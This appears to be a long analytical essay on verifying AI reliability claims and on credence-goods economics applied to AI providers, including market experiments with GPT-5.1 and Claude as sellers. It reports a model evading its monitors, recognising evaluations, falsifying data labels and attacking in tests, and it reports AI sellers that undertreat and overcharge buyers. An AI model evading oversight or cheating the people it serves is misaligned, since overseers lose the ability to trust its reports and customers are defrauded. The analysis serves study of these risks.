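To support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 100,000, like the one that led to Texas's settlement with the hospital software company Pieces Technologies, a customer would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no failures. If the customer finds one failure, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of outputs checked, so the total needed rises to about 474,000.

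In OpenAI's coding simulation of 54,218 tasks, the monitor never gave Astra its most severe flag, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The same formula puts the upper bound on the rate of these flags at about 1 in 18,000 tasks. A company that runs a million such tasks a week could therefore have about 55 of these incidents a week without contradicting OpenAI's result. There may well be none, but the simulation was too small to show that.

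These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and supporting a claimed failure rate of under 1 in 100,000 requires 600,000 outputs. This matters for the coding simulation because the reviewer was a language model that read Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

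Human review is expensive. At two minutes per output, reviewing 300,000 outputs takes 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. A medical summary would probably take longer because the reviewer also has to read the patient's record, and the reviewer needs clinical training. A customer could use a second language model instead, but would then have to know how often that model misses an error, which is another rate claim.

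The same arithmetic applies to sellers. A company that advertises a failure rate of under 1 in 100,000 on the basis of testing should be able to show that somebody reviewed hundreds of thousands of outputs. A customer can ask how many outputs were reviewed and who reviewed them. If the answer is 2,000, the testing cannot support the claim, even if the claim is true.

Even a large sample shows how a model behaves only on the kind of input tested. When the UK AI Security Institute changed only its instructions, to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra's attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Apollo Research, another outside tester, ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs when Apollo changed only the prompt, to explain the harm that inaccurate data would do.

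The inputs used for a card's tests can make a model look better or worse than it will be for a given customer. OpenAI says its employees' coding tasks differ from those of outside users, so the simulation may understate the problems customers will have. For many other tests it chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that these error rates are higher than in ordinary use. A hospital that wants to summarise discharge notes would learn little from either kind of test. It would have to test the model on a sample of its own notes, and test again if it began using the model for something else.

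### Differences between the tested model and the product

Outside testers often work on a version that no customer will use. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that had OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off and rarely refused requests in a test on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout. The testing improved the model but made SecureBio's first result out of date before the public release on 17 November.

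Developers also change products after release. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it restricted the model's help with building rival AI models. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quoted Anthropic's original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". A customer who got a poor answer could not have told whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards had limited its answer. Two days later, Anthropic revised the card to say that it had changed the safeguard to pass such requests to a model from the Opus series.

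Safeguards can also differ between products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. thezvi found that, with the earlier Fable 5, a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went to the weaker Opus 4.8. If a developer measures biology skills with such safeguards off, a customer of the general version may never get the performance reported in the card.

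The difference can also make the product safer than the card suggests. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without the filters and monitors it uses in its products. In simulated office tasks, it tested models with and without a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI's users get the policy by default. A developer who builds an agent without one should expect results closer to the rates without the policy.

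Some changes to a model aren't visible in the interface. A provider may save money by running the model with less precise numbers than the developer used in testing, which is called quantization. The transparency index includes a question about whether companies disclose this for their main sales channels. A provider could also serve a different model, which customers can sometimes detect with specialised tests.

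Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reports in the 2026 card that Apollo Research tested Astra at its highest effort setting and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples.

### What a published claim is good for

A specific claim in a card is useful even to buyers who cannot test it, because someone else may be able to. ARC Prize could compare 62.7% with OpenAI's 99.9% because OpenAI had named a test and a score. A rival with a large budget can repeat a public benchmark, and a regulator can demand the records behind a private one. Mitchell and colleagues expected this use from the start, listing people affected by a model among the card's readers and suggesting that they could use the card to pursue remedies.

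In a dispute, a customer has to show what the developer claimed on the day of purchase, and change logs help them do so. OpenAI's log records the corrected HealthBench scores and the removal of a comparison chart from the section on how Astra reasons about being graded. If a developer quietly replaced its card, customers would have only the copies they had happened to save.

Some statements are also more credible because they hurt the seller. OpenAI did not have to report the UK institute's 60 attacks in its card, or state that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. A reader can give such admissions more weight than a claim that the model is the safest yet. But they don't show that the card is complete, since the developer still decides which unfavourable results to include.

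Specific claims expose a developer to more risk than vague ones. A company that publishes a failure rate risks being publicly wrong, which it can avoid by warning only of possible "harmful content". If regulators punish false figures but don't require companies to publish any, the safest course for a cautious company is to publish none. Penalties for false claims therefore work better when the law also requires developers to make specific claims.

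## Why sellers misdescribe: the credence-goods model

A seller who knows more than its customers can cheat them, but does not always gain by doing so. Some earlier theories predicted cheating and others did not. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a model to work out when sellers gain from cheating, and traced most of the disagreement to a few assumptions about what customers can observe, what the law requires of sellers and how easily customers can go elsewhere. Under some conditions, competition pushes sellers towards prices at which cheating earns them nothing.

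### A provider with two models

In the original version, a car has either a minor fault or a major one. A cheap repair fixes only the minor fault, an expensive repair fixes both, and the driver doesn't know which fault the car has. The same structure fits an AI provider that can answer with a small language model or a large one. The small model solves only easy tasks, and the large one also solves hard tasks. The customer can't tell whether their task is easy or hard, but the provider can.

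Later researchers have reused the numbers Dulleck and colleagues chose for their experiment. Half of all tasks are hard. A solved task is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one nothing. An answer from the small model costs the provider 2, and one from the large model costs 6. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

Each provider posts two whole-number prices, one per model, before it sees the task. Customers compare the prices, pick a provider and must then accept what it does. Everyone knows the costs and the odds, and cares only about money. The theory also assumes that a provider is honest when honesty and dishonesty would earn it the same.

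The provider can cheat through undertreatment (using the small model on a hard task), overtreatment (using the large model on an easy one), or overcharging (running the small model and billing for the large one).

### With no rule, everyone gets the small model

Suppose customers cannot see which model answered and have no remedy if the answer fails. A provider charges 3 for its small model, which costs 2 to run, and 7 for its large model, which costs 6. It earns 1 if it runs either model and bills the matching price, but 5 if it runs the small model and bills 7. The provider therefore runs the small model and bills 7 for every task.

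Customers foresee this, so they ignore the lower price and expect a solution only half the time. If the higher price is p, they can expect

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p.

At a price of 3, a customer's expected payoff is 2, which is better than staying out. At a price of 4 it falls to 1, and nobody buys. Since 3 is also the lowest whole-number price that earns the provider a profit, competition drives the price to 3. Customers then average 2, and providers earn 1 per customer. Erlei (2025) derives this result in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* for a market with four sellers and four buyers.

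This outcome is wasteful. The large model would cost 4 more on a hard task but produce a solution worth 10, so each hard task left unsolved loses 6. A provider cannot fix this by promising to run the large model for 7, because customers know that once they have agreed to pay 7, the provider would still earn more by running the small model.

The market can also disappear. If a solution were worth 9 instead of 10, customers would earn an average of 1.5 at a price of 3, so they would all stay out.

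### With verifiability, equal markups remove the reason to cheat

Now suppose customers can see which model answered, though they still cannot judge whether the task needed it. The provider can no longer bill for a model it didn't run. Its profit on an answer is the price of the model used minus the cost of running it, which economists call the markup. What it does depends on which markup is larger:

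- If the large model has the larger markup, the provider uses it for everything. Competition brings its price down to 7, and customers get 10 − 7 = 3.
- If the small model has the larger markup, the provider uses that for everything. The price falls to 3, and customers average 2, as they did without any rule.
- If the markups are equal, the provider has no reason to choose the wrong model. Competition brings the prices to 3 and 7, each 1 above cost. Every task gets solved at an average price of 5, so customers average 5.

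Customers can work this out from the price lists, so they choose providers that charge the same markup on every service, and other providers lose customers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that garages may follow this logic when they charge the same hourly rate for every repair.

The result is fragile because equal markups only make the provider indifferent between the models. If it could charge 7.01 for the large model, it would earn slightly more from that model and use it on every task.

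### With liability, one price does the same job

Under liability, the provider must solve the task, but the customer cannot see which model ran. The cheapest approach is to use the small model on easy tasks and the large one on hard tasks. The provider has no reason to run the large model on an easy task, since it can bill for the large model without running it.

Customers expect the higher price on every bill, so they compare providers on that price alone. The average task costs 4 to serve, competition brings the price to 5, and customers again pay 5 on average. A provider may overcharge a customer with an easy task by billing for a large model that never ran. But customers expected to pay 5 anyway, and the provider can eliminate the false bill by posting a single price of 5 for any task.

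| Rule | Prices | Model used | Frauds the rule leaves possible | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 for any task | Always the small one | All three | 2 |
| Verifiability | 3 and 7 | The one the task needs | Undertreatment, overtreatment | 5 |
| Liability | 5 for any task | The one the task needs | Overtreatment, overcharging | 5 |
| Both | 4 and 6, for example | The one the task needs | Overtreatment | 5 |

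With both rules in place, the markups no longer have to be equal. At prices of 4 and 6, the provider earns 2 on the small model and nothing on the large one. It therefore prefers the small model, but liability stops it from using that model on hard tasks.

Competition mainly determines who gets the gains. When Dulleck and colleagues match each customer with a single seller, the predicted prices rise to 6 and 10 under verifiability and to 8 under liability. Customers then earn only 2 on average, but sellers still solve every problem. With neither rule, trade stops, because sellers in this version would earn only 1 by trading and can also get 1.6 by staying out.

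### The three frauds on an AI bill

A flat monthly subscription gives a provider a reason to undertreat. The fee stays the same whichever model answers, so each use of the large model reduces profit. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a similar case in American health maintenance organisations, which treat their members for a fixed fee. This arrangement works well in theory if the organisation is liable for insufficient treatment, but patients have complained of getting too little treatment, and some organisations have obtained relief from liability.

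Charging per token lets providers overcharge. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* gives the example of the word "Damascus", which a provider can split into two tokens or four. If the model generated two, the provider can report four, and the customer sees the same word either way. Pricing by the character would remove the incentive to misreport the split, because the word has eight letters however the provider splits it. The provider could still gain by writing a longer answer.

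An auditor could also make the token count verifiable. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that detected several misreporting schemes within about 70 outputs, while keeping the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider below 5%. The auditor needs access to the model's next-token probabilities. But as *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) points out, an accurate count doesn't show that the task needed so many tokens, so providers still have a reason to add computation.

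Common pricing methods increase the incentive to overtreat. A provider that adds 25% to its costs earns 0.5 on a small-model answer and 1.5 on a large-model one. Because the same percentage yields a larger markup on the large model, the provider earns more by using it for every answer.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A provider can answer medical questions with little reasoning, at 70% accuracy and a cost of $0.25, or with much more reasoning, at 90% accuracy and a cost of $1. It charges 25% above cost, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The extra reasoning is worth $0.40 to the user but adds about $0.94 to the price. The provider still prefers the extra reasoning because its profit rises from about 6 cents to 25 cents. The user stays because the only rival offers even worse value.

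Nobody lies in this example, and users know each provider's average accuracy and price. The waste arises because competition is too weak to prevent it, so better disclosure alone would not remove it. Using data from open models on mathematics, science and general questions, Artola Velasco and colleagues estimated that such a market could be up to 19% inefficient.

A seller who secretly replaces the advertised model with a weaker one can commit two frauds at once. The customer overpays even if the task is easy and the answer is good, and if the task is hard, the answer also fails.

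### When claims cost nothing

In the credence-goods model, the provider can solve every task and chooses whether to do so. Real tools and agents also differ in ability, and a buyer with no experience of them may have only their descriptions to judge them by. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies George Akerlof's 1970 theory of markets with hidden quality to this problem. In Akerlof's example, buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only the price of an average car, so owners of good cars stop selling.

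In Mittal's version, reliable sellers succeed at a task with probability r_H and unreliable ones with the lower probability r_L. Any seller can publish any description for free, and nobody checks it. Suppose a certain wording did persuade buyers that a tool was reliable. Unreliable sellers would copy it, since they would gain work at no cost, and the wording would stop being informative. Buyers therefore expect the same success rate from everyone:

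ρ = λr_H + (1 − λ)r_L,

where λ is the share of reliable sellers. Economists call this pooling. With Mittal's illustrative values of 0.92 and 0.55, and half the sellers reliable, buyers would expect any tool to succeed 73.5% of the time.

The average then falls, because making a tool reliable takes testing and perhaps a more expensive AI model, and a seller who pays for these gets no more trust than one who doesn't. Sellers who care only about money won't pay, so λ drops to zero and buyers get tools that work 55% of the time. Mittal's simulated market collapses in this way within a few rounds. The simulation uses invented numbers and no real agents, so it illustrates the argument without testing it.

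Honesty can pay if false claims become expensive enough. Let g be what an unreliable seller gains by passing as reliable, and c the extra cost of sustaining the pretence. This cost might come from passing a buyer's test, obtaining a third party's attestation or losing business after discovery. If reliable sellers can prove their quality for free, buyers can tell the two types apart when

c > g.

A reliable seller's cost of proof, c_H, must be no more than g, or the seller won't provide it. An unreliable seller's total cost, c_H + c, must exceed g.

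Future business can supply part of c. Suppose buyers detect a false claim with probability p in each period, and the seller values income in the next period at δ times income now. Mittal puts the expected loss at roughly

pgδ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, this exceeds g if p is above about 11%. An agent that calls a tool every day may detect a broken feature that often. If the seller promises to keep no record of queries, p may be close to zero, so the prospect of future business gives the seller little reason to be honest.

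Mittal's buyers know that claims anyone can make are worthless. AI agents seem more trusting, since the models tested by Li, Qiao and Gao chose an email tool for its cc field without any evidence that the field worked. If buyers believe what they read, overclaiming not only earns a seller average trust but also takes work away from sellers who describe their tools accurately.

However, most tools in the survey by Shi and colleagues had descriptions that matched their code, which is hard to reconcile with a market where everyone overclaims. This may be partly because the descriptions mostly stated what a tool does, while Mittal's theory concerns how reliably it does it. Many developers may also gain little from extra calls to their tools.

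### Where AI markets differ from the theory

Customers can recognise equal markups only if they know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "obviously a very strong assumption". An API customer sees the price of each model but not what it costs to run. Suppose one provider cuts the cost of running the large model from 6 to 5. Customers who see prices of 3 and 7 still assume equal markups, but the markups are now 1 and 2, so the provider gains by using the large model on everything.

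*Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li and Ouyang, 2016) shows that this problem is general. If sellers' costs differ and customers cannot observe them, prices that give one seller equal markups give another seller unequal markups. Li and Ouyang still find that adding verifiability to liability makes the market more efficient. It can lead to some unnecessary treatment, but customers accept expensive treatment more often, so sellers solve more of the serious problems.

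An auction might reveal providers' costs. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform where providers bid for users' queries. The cheapest provider that meets a quality threshold wins, and the platform pays it the second-lowest bid. Because a provider's own bid doesn't set its payment, it has no reason to exaggerate its costs. The platform still needs a way to measure quality, which is difficult for answers that users cannot judge.

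Customers of AI providers can also get a second opinion cheaply by sending the same task elsewhere. This undermines the single price of 5, at which easy tasks subsidise hard ones, because a rival could accept only easy tasks and charge 3 for them. The original provider would be left with hard tasks that cost it 6 each, and would have to raise its price. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers then specialise, and customers try a cheap seller first and move to an expensive one if necessary. Every task still gets solved, but hard ones are diagnosed twice. With these numbers and prices close to cost, this happens if an extra diagnosis costs less than 2.

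A provider with little competition can also exploit differences between customers. It might offer customers with mostly easy tasks honest routing between models, and offer those with mostly hard tasks a plan that always uses the large model. The second plan wastes computation on its customers' easy tasks. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, find that sellers provide too much quality in this way when customers differ mainly in how much they cost to serve.

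Many agent tools are free to call, so there are no markups to equalise. If the operator pays for the computation and charges nothing, it loses 2 on a small-model answer and 6 on a large one, which gives it an incentive to use the small model. Its income, if any, comes from elsewhere, such as subscriptions or the data it collects. An operator that can sell users' query histories gains by keeping them, and deletion would be equally profitable only if somebody paid the operator as much to delete them. A hobbyist may gain nothing either way, in which case a wrong description is more likely to be accidental than deliberate.

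**Mistaken sellers.** A real provider has to predict which tasks are hard and can be wrong, although the theory assumes that it always knows. Equal markups don't reward it for predicting carefully, because it earns 1 per task even if it guesses. Liability gives it a better reason to be careful, because if the small model fails, it has to pay for the large one as well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2007), in *Experts vs. Discounters*, study sellers whose diagnosis takes effort that customers cannot observe. Customers may take an expert's advice and then buy from a discounter who offers none, which gives experts a reason to withhold advice.

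Sellers can also be wrong about their own products. Mittal calls an agent "confident-wrong" when it gives a fluent but false answer with no sign of doubt, and notes that language models are poor judges of their own competence. A penalty that applies regardless of intent would give sellers a reason to test their products before describing them.

The credence-goods model assumes that customers learn whether their problem was solved. A layperson who gets a faulty tax summary from an AI tool may not notice the error, and so cannot demand a remedy. Even a visible failure may not show that the provider cheated. Dulleck and Kerschbamer make this point about medicine, where good treatment sometimes fails. Similarly, a large model can fail at a hard task even when it was the right model to use.

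Privacy promises are harder still. Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider a market in which customers cannot tell whether a seller has provided any service at all. Sellers then provide none, and trade stops however much customers value the service. A customer who pays an operator to delete queries is in nearly the same position. Deletion costs the operator something and leaves the answer unchanged, so an operator who cares only about money would take the fee and not delete the queries. The theory assumes that sellers are this selfish, so experiments have to test whether real sellers are.

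## Market experiments with human and AI traders

The first large laboratory test of these predictions found many honest sellers, but also enough cheating to ruin the market when sellers didn't have to solve the buyer's problem. Dulleck and colleagues ran it with 936 students and published the results in 2011. Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds and earned an average of 14 euros. The odds, costs and payoffs were the same as for the provider with two models, but a cheap service (cost 2) replaced the small model and an expensive one (cost 6) replaced the large one. Sellers and buyers each got 1.6 if they didn't trade.

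The experiment tested all 16 combinations of four market features: liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. With competition, buyers could choose among four sellers; otherwise, the computer paired each buyer with one seller per round. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but they never learned how those sellers had treated other buyers.

Each cell below shows the share of buyers who traded, the market's efficiency and the share of hard problems that sellers undertreated. Efficiency is 0% if nobody trades and 100% if sellers solve every problem at the lowest cost. Liability rules out undertreatment.

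| Rule | Neither competition nor reputation | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% / 18% / 53% | 63% / 27% / 56% | 73% / 13% / 73% | 85% / 14% / 64% |
| Verifiability | 50% / 16% / 60% | 60% / 30% / 38% | 88% / 34% / 53% | 93% / 46% / 36% |
| Liability | 82% / 84% / – | 76% / 72% / – | 99% / 92% / – | 98% / 96% / – |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% / 81% / – | 76% / 71% / – | 98% / 88% / – | 99% / 93% / – |

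In the baseline market, with neither competition nor reputation, efficiency was under 20% without liability and over 80% with it. Verifiability alone made no significant difference. Without liability, buyers earned an average of only 1.00 to 1.06 per round, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. They were slow to learn this, buying again in the next round 57% of the time after a seller solved their problem and 32% of the time after undertreatment.

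Theory predicted that the baseline market, which had neither rule, would collapse. It survived partly because 27% of the 48 sellers supplied the right service in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have earned them more. Another 27% always supplied the cheap service and billed for the expensive one.

Verifiability looks more useful in the markets with competition, where efficiency was 34% with verifiability and 13% without it. When buyers could also recognise sellers, the figures were 46% and 14%. Most AI providers have competitors, so these markets resemble theirs more closely than the baseline does. Even in these markets, efficiency under verifiability was less than half that under liability.

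The liability results are a best case, because the software prevented sellers from undertreating. Nobody had to prove a failure, hire a lawyer or collect from a bankrupt seller. When sellers had to compete under liability, they earned between 1.15 and 1.31 per round, less than the 1.6 they could have earned by staying out. In a real market, some would probably leave or raise their prices.

### Why verifiability failed

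Under verifiability, a seller in the baseline market should charge 6 for the cheap service and 10 for the expensive one, a markup of 4 on each. Only about 4% of the price lists had equal markups of any size, and about 95% rewarded undertreatment.

The most popular prices were 6 and 8, which look fair. If the seller is honest, buyer and seller each gain 4 from an easy problem and 2 from a hard one. But the seller can earn 4 instead of 2 on a hard problem by supplying the cheap service, in which case the buyer pays 6 and gets nothing.

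Equal markups didn't guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either service, yet sellers supplied the expensive service for 38% of easy problems. The expensive service cut the buyer's gain from 6 to 2, the same as the seller's. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers dislike earning less than the buyer. With equal markups, they could close the gap without earning less themselves.

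Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016) tested this explanation in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* by fixing prices and observing which service sellers chose. Fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved as the standard model assumes, putting their own income first and helping the buyer when it cost them nothing. A large majority acted as if they wanted either a higher combined income or a more equal split, and a minority seemed willing to hurt the buyer.

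This mixture of motives can explain the results under all three rules. Theory predicts the worst outcome when there is no rule, so kind sellers can only improve it. With verifiability, the predicted outcome is the best possible, and envious or spiteful sellers can only make it worse. Such sellers can do little harm under liability, because supplying an unnecessary expensive service costs them 4 more and can leave the buyer's bill unchanged.

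Companies may be less prone to envy than students, so this part of the explanation may not apply to AI providers. A provider has little reason to waste computation just because a customer is getting a bargain. The pricing problem could still apply, since a provider that sets prices by what looks reasonable can also end up with unequal markups.

The experiment also suggested that the folk advice to have the mechanic leave the replaced part in the trunk would not help much. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had given this advice themselves in 2006, as they and Sutter acknowledged in 2011.

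### Cheating outside the laboratory

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call the 2011 design "paradigmatic" for laboratory work on credence goods. Their review also covers field experiments, in which researchers sent undercover customers to real businesses:

- In Switzerland, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some.
- More than half of the repairs that mechanics carried out during one set of undercover visits were unnecessary.
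- Austrian computer shops charged about €70 for a repair, and over 80% more when they heard that insurance would pay.
- In Athens, 20% of taxi drivers overcharged ordinary passengers, and 37% overcharged those who said their employer would reimburse the fare.

These four studies show that cheating is common outside the laboratory, but none of them varied liability or verifiability, so they can't confirm that liability works better. The taxi result may apply to AI agents used at work, because the employer usually pays for the tokens and the employee has little reason to question how many a task took.

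The field experiments found a lot of overtreatment, but sellers in the baseline laboratory markets overtreated only 2% to 6% of easy problems. Dulleck and colleagues note that these sellers set their own prices and rarely chose ones that rewarded overtreatment. In medicine, insurers or governments often set the fees and may pay more for the more expensive procedure. An AI provider that adds a fixed percentage to its costs also earns more from the more expensive service, so the laboratory results may understate overtreatment in AI markets.

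Laboratory buyers also had to accept whatever service and bill the seller chose. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe later theoretical work in which verifiability can outperform liability when customers can refuse an expensive recommendation. The ranking in the 2011 experiment may therefore not hold for a customer who can see a quote and cancel the job.

### The same market with GPT-5.1

AI agents might do better than students because they can work through the theory before setting a price. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play all eight roles in the competitive version of the market. The costs and payoffs were the same, except that a seller without customers earned nothing. They simulated 600 markets lasting one round and 240 lasting 16 rounds.

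Sellers' prompts either gave no objective or included one sentence telling them to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise the two sides' total payoff. Their behaviour depended heavily on this instruction. In a one-round market with no rule, sellers with no objective and those told to maximise their own payoff always planned to supply the cheap service and bill for the expensive one. The other two groups planned almost no fraud, apart from some overtreatment by sellers told to care only about fairness.

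In the one-round markets without a rule, almost nobody bought unless the seller maximised the total payoff. Those sellers attracted nearly every buyer, but only by setting prices so low that they lost money on average. Under liability, every buyer bought, whatever the seller's objective.

Erlei and Meub left liability out of the longer markets because it had already solved the problem. Prices fell over the first few rounds, and most buyers then entered. The table compares these markets with the 2011 experiment, using the conditions with competition but no reputation. Each cell shows the figure for no rule first, then the figure for verifiability.

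| Sellers | Buyers who traded | Hard problems undertreated | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73%, 88% | 73%, 53% | 5.35, 5.19 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77%, 99% | 99.8%, 100% | 4.66, 2.70 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67%, 89% | 100%, 97% | 3.95, 2.67 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100%, 94% | 2%, 0.2% | 4.37, 5.80 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 100%, 100% | 6%, 3% | 3.43, 4.27 |

Student sellers cheated some of the time, while AI sellers cheated either nearly always or hardly ever. Among the honest AI sellers, those with a preference for fairness still supplied the expensive service for 26% of easy problems with no rule and 39% under verifiability. This fits the explanation that some student sellers overtreat to make payoffs more equal.

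AI buyers also concentrated on the cheapest offer. In the condition with no rule and no objective, sellers with any customers served an average of 3.0 of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 among the students. If real agents shop this way, a provider could win most of the market by slightly undercutting its rivals, even at a price that only makes sense if it plans to cheat.

### Buyers who look at prices and ignore markups

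In the one-round markets with verifiability, the AI buyers missed what prices implied about how sellers would behave. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged an average of 5 for the cheap service and 9 for the expensive one. The markup is the same on both, so in theory sellers should serve honestly and buyers should gain 3 on average, but nobody bought. Sellers without an objective charged 4 and 7, which makes it more profitable to provide the cheap service every time. A buyer can expect only 5 − 4 = 1 from that offer, less than the 1.6 from staying out, but every buyer accepted it.

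Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI buyers respond to low prices and don't work out what the markups will lead the seller to do. They also suggest that the buyers distrusted sellers who had nothing to gain from honesty. That distrust was reasonable, since those sellers, whose markups were equal, planned widespread undertreatment. But it can't explain why buyers accepted the 4-and-7 offer, under which cheating was profitable.

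Low prices compensated buyers for some of the fraud. At the price of about 2.70 that buyers paid under verifiability, a buyer whose hard problems always go unsolved still expects to earn 2.30, more than by staying out. The information the AI traders had should have produced honest service, but the outcome was close to what the theory predicts for a market with no rule at all, in which everyone gets the cheap service for 3.

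With no rule, buyers could keep purchasing even at a loss. When they could recognise sellers who maximised their own payoff, they paid an average of 4.11 and those sellers undertreated every hard problem. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, that leaves a buyer with 0.89 per purchase. Buyers did not stay away, even though each agent had a record of its own past prices and payoffs.

### Reputation and an uneven mix of problems

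Erlei and Meub report that reputation in AI markets raised total income from 14.6 to 20.2 per round when the sellers had no objective and no rule to follow, but lowered it from 15.2 to 9.8 when the sellers maximised their own payoff.

Much of this reversal seems to come from the mix of problems that buyers happened to have. If sellers use the cheap service for everything, each easy problem adds 8 to the total gain and each hard one subtracts 2. With equal numbers of each, four buyers can create at most 12 per round. The payoff-maximising sellers undertreated every hard problem, so a total of 15.2 is possible only if most problems were easy. The paper's averages for trade and income imply that about 69% were easy in the markets without reputation, against 47% in those with it. With an even mix, both kinds of market would have made between 10 and 11 per round, and the harm from reputation would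 have disappeared.

The same correction shrinks the benefit for sellers without an objective from about 5.6 per round to about 2. For these sellers, the paper also finds that verifiability lowered total income in the markets without reputation, but with an even mix, verifiability would have raised total income slightly, from about 10.7 to 11.9.

The sellers' plans are better evidence, because Erlei and Meub recorded them separately for easy and hard problems. With no rule, sellers without an objective planned to undertreat about 6 percentage points less often when buyers could recognise them. Payoff-maximising sellers barely changed. Under verifiability, fairness-minded sellers planned about 13 points more undertreatment but 29 points less overtreatment when buyers could recognise them. So the effect of reputation changes direction with the seller's objective, but it was small for the two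 groups that cheated most.

### When people buy from an AI seller

Erlei ran one-round markets that mixed people with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude played both sides, no buyer bought without liability, whatever the seller's objective, and every buyer bought with it. Without liability, GPT-5.1 buyers still bought in three of the eight combinations of rule and objective. Whether a market collapses can therefore depend on which model is used.

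The prompts may also have encouraged cheating. In both studies, the models had instructions to pretend to be participants and not to break character. Sellers without liability also read that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. A deployed agent would have different instructions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The results show that these models cheat readily in such a game, but not how often a commercial agent would cheat its customers.

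Erlei also recruited about 300 people online to sell and about 300 to buy. With no rule, 66% of buyers approached a human seller. Verifiability made no difference, but liability raised the share to about 80%. The human sellers used equal markups more often than Claude did, and their prices mostly gave them no reason to undertreat. The rarity of equal markups therefore can't be the whole reason that verifiability fails.

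Only about 30% of the human sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer, which is one reason the human markets reached 61% of their maximum income with no rule. The 61% isn't comparable with the 18% in the 2011 experiment, because Erlei counts the income of people who stay out. By his measure, a market where nobody trades would still reach 27%.

With no rule in place, only 44% to 50% of buyers approached Claude when it replaced the human sellers and was instructed to maximise the seller's payoff. Efficiency fell to 37% or 38%. Under liability, buyers were as willing to use Claude as a person, since neither could leave their problem unsolved.

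One version of Claude received the results of 300 earlier human purchases in its prompt. Under verifiability, it charged 4 and 8, prices with equal markups, and attracted as many buyers as the human sellers did. An honest seller at those prices would give buyers an average payoff of 4. Claude undertreated every hard problem, so buyers could expect only 1. It had picked up prices that people trust, but the human sellers who charged them were usually honest. A customer who has learned from human sellers to trust equal markups could be misled in the same way.

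### Disclosing the AI's instructions

An AI seller's objective can be written down and shown to buyers, unlike a person's motives. In an experiment, Erlei let human sellers delegate their decisions to Claude. Most did so, and more did when they could also choose its objective. A small majority of those who delegated chose an objective that took the buyer's payoff into account.

Disclosing the sellers' objectives changed which sellers buyers chose. With no rule and the objectives hidden, 53% of buyers chose a Claude seller that maximised its own side's payoff. These sellers tended to charge the lowest prices, and people, like the AI buyers, chose low prices when they had little else to judge by. When buyers could see the objectives, that share fell to 11%, while the share choosing a Claude seller that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. More buyers entered the market, and efficiency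 rose from 52% to 74%.

When every AI seller had to maximise its own payoff, disclosure instead reduced participation from 70% to 56%, because buyers who learned the objective were more likely to stay away. This hurt sellers but protected buyers from likely cheating. Under liability, disclosure did not significantly change efficiency.

Sellers still had a reason to keep selfish instructions secret. With no rule in place, they earned the most, 1.9 each on average, when their AI maximised their own payoff and buyers didn't know it. They earned 1.5 when they could choose the objective and buyers could see it. The researchers disclosed the objectives themselves, always truthfully, so sellers had no chance to lie about them. Sellers also didn't know that buyers might see their choice, so they had no reason to pick a kind objective just to impress buyers.

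A real provider that publishes its AI's instructions is making a hidden-property claim. Customers can read that the agent is told to put their interests first, but they can't see whether the running system uses the same prompt or whether the model follows it. Erlei's simulations show that even a genuine objective can be a poor guide to how an agent will behave. Under liability, Claude sellers with the objective of maximising the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, since overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total.

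### Cheating that buyers cannot see

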